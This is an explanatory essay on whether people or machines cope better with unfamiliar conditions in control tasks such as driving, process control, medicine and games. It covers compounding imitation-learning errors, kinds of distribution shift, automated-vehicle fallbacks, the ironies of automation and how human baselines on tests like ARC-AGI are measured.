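# Do people handle unfamiliar conditions better than machines? The evidence from games, driving, process control and medicine

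## What counts as an unfamiliar condition in a control task

Automatic controllers fly aircraft, regulate power stations and chemical plants, drive taxis and recommend medical treatment. Most have a pilot, operator, driver or doctor who takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. The usual justification is that people adapt better than machines when conditions change, an idea that goes back at least to the psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what each does well. But conditions can change in many ways. Fog, a damaged wing, a new disease and a police officer waving traffic through a red light are each unfamiliar to some controllers, and a controller that copes with one of them may fail at another.

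These jobs are control tasks, meaning that each decision changes what happens next. The controller, whether a person or a machine, observes the situation, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result before deciding again. A driver who turns the wheel too far, for example, then sees a different view of the road, and may correct the error or make it worse. Sorting photographs into cats and dogs is not a control task, because a wrong label on one photograph does not change the next one.

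### Why an early error costs more in a loop

Researchers have calculated how much a control loop can increase the mistakes of machines that learn by copying recorded examples of an expert, a method called imitation learning. Suppose a machine has copied a good driver and, in the situations that driver got into, picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Over $T$ separate predictions it would make $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average. In a loop, where each action affects the next situation, the first mistake can carry the car somewhere the good driver never went, such as halfway onto the verge, where the machine has no example to copy. In the worst case every later step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then makes all the steps from $t$ to $T$ wrong, and adding these up, weighted by their probability, gives an average of roughly $T^2\epsilon/2$ mistakes. *A Reduction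 of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives $T^2\epsilon$ as the upper bound on how much worse the machine performs than the expert, and points to problems where the gap does grow with the square of $T$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the average is a tenth of a mistake for separate predictions and about five mistakes for the worst-case loop.

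The extra cost grows more slowly when the expert can recover quickly from the machine's errors. Ross and colleagues use $u$ for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task runs, and the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. Here $\epsilon$ has to be the error rate in the situations the machine's own actions lead to, which is why their training method, DAgger, lets the learner act while the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches. Although $u$ comes from a proof about training, it also describes a human fallback rather well, because it measures how much damage a machine's error can do when somebody competent steps in at once. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of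 Imitation Learning* (2020) adds that without extra assumptions no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, because a learner has no information about what to do in states it never visited.

An imitator's errors can grow faster when actions vary continuously, as steering angles and throttle settings do, than when they are discrete, like moves on a board. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a simple, smooth imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system damps out disturbances. The growth stays mild if the expert's demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. In their simulations, committing to a short run of actions at a time also helped, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that compounding errors are a common argument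 for building robots that way. All these results concern machines that copy an expert. A machine that learns by trial and error, as many game-playing programs do, encounters the results of its own mistakes during training and has some chance to learn how to recover from them.

### Diagnosis and treatment as a loop

Diagnosis as a whole takes place over time, although a radiologist's reading of a single scan is close to sorting photographs. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it and settle on a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until they judge that they know enough. They can begin treatment before they are certain and use the patient's response as further evidence.

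Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned this cycle into a test. They gave the doctor or AI model only a short summary of each of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model then had to ask questions, order tests at a price and decide when to give one final diagnosis. A separate language model held the case file and released a finding only in reply to a specific request. An exam question that supplies every finding at the start cannot show whether a doctor would stop too soon or cling to an early guess. These errors can compound as steering errors do, because a wrong first guess affects which tests the doctor orders and therefore what evidence the doctor sees.

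The comparison with steering is inexact in several ways. In this test, a question changes what the diagnostician knows but not the disease, so a bad question only wastes time and money. Treatment does change the disease, and in *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) describe it as a control problem in which the patient's state depends on the treatment, chance and features particular to that patient. They object that standard methods divide this process into equal time steps. Clinicians measure and adjust at irregular intervals, the illness changes between measurements, and two patients with the same readings can respond differently to the same drug. A driver who drifts out of lane usually finds out within seconds, but clinicians sometimes never learn whether a decision was right. HealthDay's *Physicians Lack Feedback on Accuracy of Diagnoses* reports the physician Gordon Schiff's argument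 that they have no systematic way to learn how their diagnoses turned out.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of a system's training or practice and the conditions it now meets. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a stricter version, which starts by writing one turn of the loop as a product of probabilities:

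$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

The factors are the starting situation $s$, the sensors' observation $o$ of it, the action $a$, the new situation $s'$, and the reward $r$, a score for how well the action turned out. A shift occurs when the rule behind at least one factor changes. Obstacles that move one cell per turn under a fixed rule make every turn look different, but a shift occurs only if the rule changes, for example if they start moving two cells per turn. By this definition, the car on the verge has not undergone a shift, because the controller steered it somewhere new while the world stayed the same. Other researchers do count such cases as shifts, and the verge is unfamiliar to the controller under either definition. The action factor covers changes in how the controller runs, such as less precise hardware. The other factors correspond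 roughly to four kinds of change seen in driving, flying and medicine.

When inputs change, the situation stays the same but the controller sees it differently. Fog, for example, changes what a camera or a driver can see. In hospitals, the usual cause is a different scanner or imaging protocol. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this acquisition shift and ranks it among the best-studied problems in the field.

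When the dynamics change, the same action has a different effect. A pilot flying with a damaged wing gets a different roll from the same control movement. The course of an illness can also change. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths from patients treated before vaccines existed. The model would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated.

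Changed rules or goals alter which action is right without changing the scene or how the vehicle handles. For example, a driver with a green light must stop if a police officer in the junction holds up a hand. A milder case in medicine is when two hospitals grade the same image on different scales. *Causality matters in medical imaging* warns that fixing this may take tedious relabelling, because the image doesn't show which scale applies.

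Rare combinations of familiar parts are harder to define. Roadworks, low sun, a cyclist and a reversing lorry are each routine, but a driver or a machine may never have met all four at once. Twenty features that are each either present or absent can combine in more than a million ways, so no training set or driving career covers them all. In the formula, these combinations mostly involve $p(s)$, the mix of situations that arise. A hospital's mix of patients can also change. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that a widely used sepsis-alert system had to be taken out of service during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the changing patient population.

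Success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with others. Wibowo and colleagues compared learning methods on published benchmarks and in small grid worlds of their own. The methods ranked differently depending on which factor had changed, and none was best for every factor. The claim that people "handle the unexpected" is likewise hard to assess until somebody specifies what changed.

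Some shifts also give no warning. Wibowo and colleagues imagine a machine that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the correct side. Then the share of starts on the left drops to 30% and, at the same time, the camera image is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so the fault can't be detected from the pictures alone, but only once the machine moves.

### Unfamiliar to whom

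A scene can be new to a machine but ordinary to a person. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in a review of how people and AI systems generalise, mention image-recognition networks that identified cows by the green background that always appeared behind them. A cow on a beach is unfamiliar to such a network, but a child would recognise it easily. They also cite work from 2018 in which noise too faint for people to perceive disrupted object-recognition networks.

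A condition can also be familiar to the machine but unfamiliar to the person. An automatic controller can be trained on thousands of simulated engine failures, while a pilot may go a whole career without one. The training text of a general model (a large AI model built on broad data and applied to many tasks) may describe a disease that the treating doctor has never seen.

People also fail to generalise in fairly regular ways. In one experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe, humans and rats learned to sort stimuli into categories, some of which followed a simple rule and some of which required weighing two features together. Both species learned both kinds. On new examples, the rats did about as well as before on each kind, but the humans got substantially worse at the categories without a simple rule. People also tend to fit a straight line to a curved relationship, and they find it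 hard to stop attending to a feature once it no longer matters. These are laboratory tasks, mostly without a control loop, so they are weak evidence about driving or flying. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a tendency to assume linear relationships could plausibly matter there. Thalmann and Schulz want comparisons to use tasks unknown to both people and machines, which is one of several measurement problems in making a fair comparison.

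### Operating domains and fallbacks

Makers of automated vehicles deal with unfamiliar conditions partly by declaring in advance where the system may run. An automated system's operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds or plant states for which it has approval; vehicle standards call this the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists geography, environment and time of day among the possible limits. Under draft United Nations rules, a manufacturer must also describe road types, speed limits, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In June 2026 a UN forum adopted global rules that require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), which is a lower standard than matching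 an expert.

An operating domain is defined on paper and may not match the conditions the system has experience of. A rare combination of conditions can arise on an approved road in approved weather, and a system may cope well a mile outside its domain. The boundary also protects people only if the vehicle can detect that it has crossed it. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* therefore asks developers to show that the vehicle detects the crossing and then either hands control to a driver or reaches a safe state by itself.

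A fallback is whoever or whatever takes control at that point. In a car, it may be the person at the wheel. Level 3 vehicles drive themselves but may ask for help. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) gives the standard definition of the fallback for these vehicles: a qualified person who is receptive to the vehicle's requests and to evident failures, and who becomes the driver when they take over. That driver can be remote. Some remote helpers only answer questions, such as whether to pass a parked van, and leave the steering to the vehicle.

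Operators in a power station or chemical plant watch automatic controllers from a control room and step in when an alarm sounds or a reading looks wrong. They may have minutes to respond where a driver has seconds, but they often have to work out the fault from instruments alone. In a clinic, a doctor who reviews a model's output before acting on it is part of every decision, so there is no takeover like the one in driving. The risk there is that the doctor approves a wrong answer.

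The fallback can also be a machine. Vehicle standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when a trip cannot continue. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, part of the work on the UN rules, gives the examples of a vehicle stopped in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a nearby parking spot. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* says one reason for such a stop is that the human driver has failed to respond to a request to take over. In that case, the machine is the fallback for the human driver, who was meant to be the fallback for the machine. A safe stop requires no ability to adapt, but it does require a safe place to stop, and there is no equivalent for an aircraft in flight or a patient in septic shock.

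Whether to rely on a person instead of a machine depends on three questions. Who copes better with conditions that are unfamiliar to them, people or machines? Is the answer changing as machines improve? And if people have an advantage, can someone who has spent the last hour watching a screen use it in the time available? The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge already doubted that they could in 1983.

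## Three views on keeping people as the fallback

Researchers hold roughly three views on keeping people as the fallback. Some think people adapt better than machines, so they should stand by to take over. Others think any human advantage lasts only until machines improve. A third group thinks people can be very good at handling surprises but lose that ability while they watch a machine work.

### People adapt better, so they should stand by

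The best-known statement of this view comes from ten psychologists who advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on the future of air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day: noticing faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. They also listed five that machines did better: moving quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculation and other deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once.

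Fitts and colleagues argued for keeping people in the system mainly because people are flexible. A machine of 1951 would stop once it had tried the kinds of solution its designer had planned for, while a person could go on trying new ones. They regarded this flexibility as insurance against complete breakdown in an emergency. An experienced controller could also handle an emergency unlike any before by drawing on similar cases, including some they had only heard about. Fitts and colleagues mentioned disasters in which automatic telephone exchanges had collapsed under the load and in which, according to informed opinion, human operators would have got at least some calls through. They doubted whether that example would generalise, and they warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do.

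The same contrast still appears in popular writing on design. Collins's *Getting the right human-machine mix* quotes Don Norman, who calls people "flexible, versatile, and creative" and machines rigid and precise.

Resilience engineering, a school of safety research that David Woods, Erik Hollnagel and others founded in the 2000s, offers a more general reason to keep people as the fallback. Designers write procedures and build automation for the situations they expect, with limited time and money, and conditions later change. Woods calls a system brittle if its performance collapses once events pass the limits its designers planned for. On this account, plants and hospitals mostly avoid collapse because the people in them notice the mismatch and adjust. They change the order of work, borrow equipment from next door, or set aside a procedure that no longer fits. In a set of slides, Hollnagel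 complains that engineers have used training, design and automation to reduce human variability, on the basis of a "strong but wrong" analogy between machines and people. He argues that people's adjustments happen every day and usually succeed, so a count of accidents that operators caused leaves out the accidents they prevented. This objection to accident counts is fair, but it also makes the view hard to test, because a prevented accident usually leaves no record.

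The cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman tried to explain people's flexibility in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that people build causal models, or working ideas of what makes things happen, while the neural networks of the time mostly learned which patterns went with which answers. Someone with a causal model can work out the likely effect of an action they have never tried. People can also learn from very few examples, because they combine parts they already understand. After seeing one unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle, a person can recognise another and make a decent guess at what the handles are for.

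Lake and colleagues illustrated the argument with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. People need far less practice than a network to learn such games, and a person who knows Frostbite can switch immediately to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible, touching every floe exactly once, or beating a friend by the smallest possible margin. A network that has learned only which moves raise the score has to be retrained for each of these goals. In this kind of shift, only the goal changes, so the person's causal model of how the ice behaves still applies.

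François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the view its most exact form. Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to judging intelligence by skill at a task, since a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. Intelligence, in Chollet's definition, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and averages, the measure gives a system credit on each task roughly in proportion to

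$$\frac{GD}{P+E}$$

where $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty (how far the test goes beyond what the system's training prepared it for), $P$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and $E$ is the relevant experience it gained in practice. Two controllers that fly equally well can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times more practice. Chollet also asks whether the developers foresaw the situation. An autopilot that copes with an engine failure because its engineers wrote a rule for engine failures has shown their foresight rather than its own ability to adapt.

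The ratio is hard to apply to people, because an adult brings a lifetime of experience and whatever evolution supplied, and both belong in the denominator. The definition also doesn't by itself show that people should be the fallback. A fallback has to act well within seconds or minutes, and a slow learner that has already practised the emergency may do that better than a quick learner who hasn't.

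The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, recently made a more cautious version of the argument. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) responded to an OpenAI model that had just done very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions that tests how quickly a player works out unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote the game mechanics down as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. Marcus had campaigned for symbolic world models of this kind for nearly a decade, and he called the result impressive and extraordinarily vindicating. But he thought the key question was how robust the ability was, and he said nobody yet knew. He expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance where answers can be verified.

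Marcus labelled the post "VERY tentative", and he does not argue in it that people should stand by. The post is compatible with that argument, though, because most situations where a fallback matters are open-ended and offer no quick way to check the answer. But the ability machines lack is no longer the one Lake and colleagues described in 2017. They presented causal models as something engineers should build into machines, so their account never implied that people would always keep their lead.

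### An advantage over weaker machines

Fitts made a similar concession in 1962. He wrote that he had fallen into a trap by making a list at all, and that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a device to do it equally well or better. The 1951 list gave inductive reasoning to people because nobody had yet built a machine that could do it. Machine learning is a way for machines to reason inductively. Those who think the human advantage is temporary expect machines to become able to do the other items too, and they add that people were never as good at some of them as the list suggests.

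In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting outcomes, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. A clinician could weigh the facts and form an opinion, or a clerk could put them into a formula based on past cases. In about twenty studies, the formula did at least as well as the clinician, with perhaps one exception.

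Meehl also described a situation in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but anyone who knows about this one can be almost certain that the professor won't go. A human fallback is supposed to do the same by noticing what the machine's designers left out.

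Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the question in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), when researchers had nearly a hundred comparisons to draw on. They accepted that broken-leg cases exist but argued that clinicians saw too many of them. In the few studies that gave clinicians the formula's answer and let them change it, they would have been more accurate if they had left it alone. In one of these studies, on progressive brain dysfunction, a decision rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly by themselves and 75% when they also had the rule's answer.

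Improving on a good formula by overruling it is hard. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor reverses 30 of its answers. Each reversal either corrects an error or creates one, so the doctor improves on the formula only if more than half of the reversals are corrections. That means catching at least 16 of the formula's 20 errors. A doctor who reverses only five answers needs to catch at least three. Overruling improves accuracy when people do it rarely and for facts as plain as a broken leg, but reduces it when they act on a hunch.

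*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions about health and behaviour with those of formulas and other mechanical rules. The mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The pattern held regardless of the clinicians' experience. Grove and Meehl had suggested in 1996 that the clinicians' few wins came partly from chance and partly from having more information than the formula. If so, some of those wins resembled broken-leg cases, and people can contribute when they have information the machine lacks.

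These studies are good evidence against trusting experts over formulas in ordinary cases, and weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions. Most of them tested single predictions about people fairly similar to those whose records were used to build the formula, and involved no control loop. But a fallback matters most when past cases no longer apply. Still, the studies show that experience and confidence are poor guides to whether somebody should intervene. Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted by Collins in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, say more broadly that the "standard partnership", in which computers do the calculations and people supply the judgment, sometimes works very badly.

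The rest of the case is that machines improve quickly. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that OpenAI would soon fix the many flaws of its image generator DALL-E. As evidence, he noted that later versions of the GPT language models had stopped making most of the mistakes on Marcus's published lists. If that pattern continues, any list of things machines can't do will go out of date, and jobs designed around it will remain after the reason for them is gone. Engineers can also copy an improved controller into every vehicle or aircraft of the same type, while each pilot has to learn separately.

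Marcus replied to Alexander that the models were getting more examples right but still had the underlying problem of lacking a cognitive model of the world. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he was still making that criticism of large language models in December 2025. Nine months later he credited Astra with building cognitive models of the world to some unknown extent. Marcus can reasonably say that he was right about what was missing. But anyone who argued for a permanent human role because machines lacked such models now needs another reason.

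Progress of this kind doesn't prove that machines will handle every surprise. A system can improve enormously on average and still fail badly in a few strange situations. Lists of known flaws also leave out the flaws nobody has found yet, which matter more in a fallback's job.

### What standing by does to a person

Fitts and colleagues urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down, although their list, one page earlier, seemed to give people that job. They wrote that monitoring is one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert. They also warned that a controller can't make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand, and that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand. They proposed that, in general, machines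 should monitor people.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, combined these worries into one argument, mostly about process plants. A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable tries to automate the operator's work, but some tasks remain because the designer can't think how to automate them. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of jobs, often with little support, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

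Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge writes that when an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, the output rises smoothly after a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has spent months watching may have become a beginner again, and can set the process swinging and then be unable to tell whether the odd readings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. A takeover usually means that something unusual is wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average at a time when they are likely to have less skill and more work.

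Operators' knowledge fades too. They need to understand how the process behaves to work out a response to a new fault, and they learn this by controlling the process and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran plants manually might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the process was behaving. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

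The operator can't rely on paying attention to keep this knowledge fresh. Bainbridge points to laboratory research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person, the person can't confirm in real time that it is deciding correctly, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

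The automatic system can also hide the fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak holds the readings steady until it can correct no further, so the operator learns of the problem only when it is already out of control. For this reason Bainbridge disputes one item on later versions of Fitts's list, which include "graceful degradation", a gradual loss of performance under strain, as a human strength. She argues that gradual failure is dangerous in an automatic system because the person watching may miss it, and that machines should therefore fail obviously.

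Practice helps with some of this, and Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or time in a simulator. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for unfamiliar conditions has to teach general strategies. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in the control room. The most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

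That last point complicates the argument from model progress. As a machine gets better, its operator intervenes less often, loses more skill, and faces more unusual problems when they do have to step in. So a person who was a useful fallback for a mediocre controller may be a poor one for an excellent controller, despite having the same underlying talent.

Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, but are less effective when they are. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to a driver who has seconds to respond, and less to an engineer who can shut down a process safely and then work out what happened. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, she would make it automatic. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are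 unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the plant.

Nearly three decades later, in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Gordon Baxter and colleagues reviewed three fields that depend on technology. They found that equipment had become faster and more reliable, but the old ironies remained and some new ones had appeared in cloud computing. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea to the standard remedies for problems between people and machines. They argue that training, procedures, better design and more automation can each increase the problem they were meant to reduce.

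Dekker had earlier criticised the habit of dividing work by list in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002), whose title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argue that automating one part of a job transforms the rest and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, whereas a list assumes that the rest stays the same. On this argument, a designer who gives routine flying to the autopilot and emergencies to the pilot, because each is better at its share, has overlooked that pilots stayed good enough for emergencies by doing the routine flying. Dekker and Woods would ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what. Woods is also a founder of resilience engineering, so the same researcher can value human adaptability highly and still think that leaving a person on standby wastes it.

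Separate scores for people and machines aren't evidence of how well either will do once they share the work. That main criticism still holds, though an engineer might reasonably object that somebody has to decide which tasks to automate, and that "getting along together" doesn't settle it.

### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about what a fair comparison would measure. Followers of Chollet want to know how much practice each side needed, because they think only that shows how well it would learn something new. Those who expect machines to overtake people think the amount of practice doesn't matter. If an automatic controller has been trained on ten thousand engine failures and the pilot on none, they argue, passengers should prefer the controller. Both positions make sense, but their supporters can draw opposite conclusions from the same test.

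The sides also disagree about whether people outperform machines in each domain. Any human advantage may exist in driving but not in diagnosis. Meehl's work suggests that people do better where they have information the machine lacks, as when a driver recognises a police officer's gesture that the car's software can't interpret. A remote operator who sees only the car's own camera images has less of this advantage. Even a machine that beats people on average may do worse than them in the situations that trigger a takeover, since those are by definition the ones in which it is failing.

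Whether people stay ahead of machines depends on which machines they are compared with. If each new generation of models fixes the weaknesses people found in the last one, the human advantage is shrinking, and a result from 2019 is weak evidence about 2026. Resilience engineers would expect new machines to meet new surprises at the limits of their abilities. If so, people would still be needed, but in different situations.

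Finally, nearly all comparisons test people who are already playing, driving or diagnosing. Bainbridge's objection is about people who have been watching, so these tests don't answer it even when people beat the machine. To answer it, researchers have to leave people idle for a while, hand them a failing system with little warning, and measure what they do next.

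## How to compare a person with a machine fairly

### The drop and the level

Suppose a machine makes the right decision 98% of the time in clear weather and 88% of the time in fog, while a person's rate falls from 88% to 85%. The machine's rate drops by ten percentage points and the person's by only three, so the person is steadier. But the machine is still better in fog, so passengers on a foggy journey should choose it. A researcher could present these results as evidence that people adapt better by reporting only the drops, or as evidence for machines by reporting only the fog scores.

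The choice of who should be in control in fog depends on how well each performs in it. The drop in performance is useful as a warning about worse conditions. If thicker fog caused each of them a second drop as large as the first, the machine would fall to 78% and the person to 82%, making the person the better choice. But the second drop might be larger or smaller, and only a test in thicker fog would show which.

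In fog the machine is wrong 12% of the time and the person 15%. Whether the person would make a good fallback depends on which decisions each gets wrong, which these figures don't show. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1.8% of cases. If the person fails wherever the machine does, both are wrong in 12% of cases and the person can't correct any of the machine's errors. Even if the errors are unrelated, the person helps only if somebody or something can tell when to switch.

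Research on image recognition has the same problem. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a new set of photographs and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first model more robust, although it is slightly less accurate on the new photographs. They also found that a model's score on the usual test almost perfectly predicted its score on a newly collected one. A model can therefore look better at handling change simply because it is better at the whole task. Their measure, effective robustness, removes this effect:

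$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_2 - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are the accuracy before and after the shift, and $\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$ is the typical accuracy after the shift for models that start at $\mathrm{acc}_1$. To tell whether the person in the fog example copes unusually well, we should compare them with machines that also score 88% in clear weather. If those machines typically score 70% in fog, the person's effective robustness is 15 percentage points.

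Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, found that five trained people were equally accurate on an old and a new set of photographs, while every model was less accurate on the new one. But some of the losses other researchers reported came from how the answers were marked. A photograph of a laptop on a desk has at least two valid labels, and a test that accepts only one will count some right answers as wrong. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that 315 networks lost roughly 6 to 14 points on the new photographs when only one label counted, but 0 to 11 points when any valid label did. Shankar and colleagues had already allowed for several labels, so this doesn't overturn their result, but it does concern the models of 2020.

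### Which people

A human baseline is the human score that researchers compare a machine with, and two baselines can give opposite results on the same test. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, is an example. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study behind the claim that people can solve 100% of the games. Members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game they played. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The 100% figure therefore means that every game in the test passed this filter, not that any one person finished them all.

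The Foundation also published results for the 25 public games, in which 145 of 342 attempts (about 42%) succeeded. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players succeeded. The private games, which the Foundation uses for official model scores, are harder for people too, according to its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The typical success rate on those may therefore be lower.

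A hard game can also pass the filter by luck. If each player has a one-in-five chance of finishing a game, at least two out of ten will finish it about 62% of the time.

However, 42% may understate what people can do when they try hard. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, so they could earn more by quickly giving up on difficult games. Half of all failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20 minutes. The Foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, but milder impatience presumably remains in the data.

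ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, shows how much the baseline matters. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, the leaderboard listed people at 100% because at least two participants had solved each task at least partly. The post's calculation from the technical report puts the average participant at 53% of the tasks at most. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about half the human score on the leaderboard but roughly equal to an average participant's. Later models scored far higher. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, reports both kinds of human score itself.

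| Test | Tasks that at least two people solved | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | 53% or lower |
| ARC-AGI-3 (public games) | 100% | 42% |
| *ARCANA* | 96% | 69% |

A panel score of this kind shows that a task is possible, which a test designer needs to know. It is a poor guide to how well a person would perform as a fallback, because a car has one driver, and even a group of ten would need a way to tell which two were right. A typical person's score is more useful for a job that almost anyone may end up doing, such as taking over control of a private car. For flying an airliner, the relevant baseline is a trained pilot. The ARC-AGI-3 study has no expert baseline, because the Foundation didn't select or train its players. Its scoring now compares a model with the median player instead of the second-best one, but the median includes only players who finished the level.

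In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 21 to 30 students play each of 20 new text games with hidden rules, and recorded each player's best and average scores over several rounds. Averaged across the games, the top student's best score was 84.3, ahead of the best AI agent's 81.8, but the top three students' was 79.1, behind the agent. On average score over all rounds, the agent beat even the top students, by 62.3 to 53.5. The top student can differ from game to game, so 84.3 is not necessarily any one person's score.

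### Which tasks

Suppose a person and a machine each solve 70% of 1,000 tasks, and their successes are unrelated. About 210 of the tasks will be ones that the person can solve and the machine can't. If a designer builds a test from only those tasks, the person will score 100% and the machine zero. A test built from the roughly 210 tasks that only the machine can solve would favour the machine just as much, but designers seldom build such a test.

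The popular belief that what is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa, goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested this belief, and that AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. If they consider only the remaining tasks, the paradox will seem true whatever the facts are. Tasks that machines do better than people, such as searching the web, get attention mainly as products.

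ARC-AGI-3 includes only games that people can finish and that a program making random moves almost never can. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim of the series of tests as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence. A gap at launch was therefore partly a result of the test's design, though it was real for those games.

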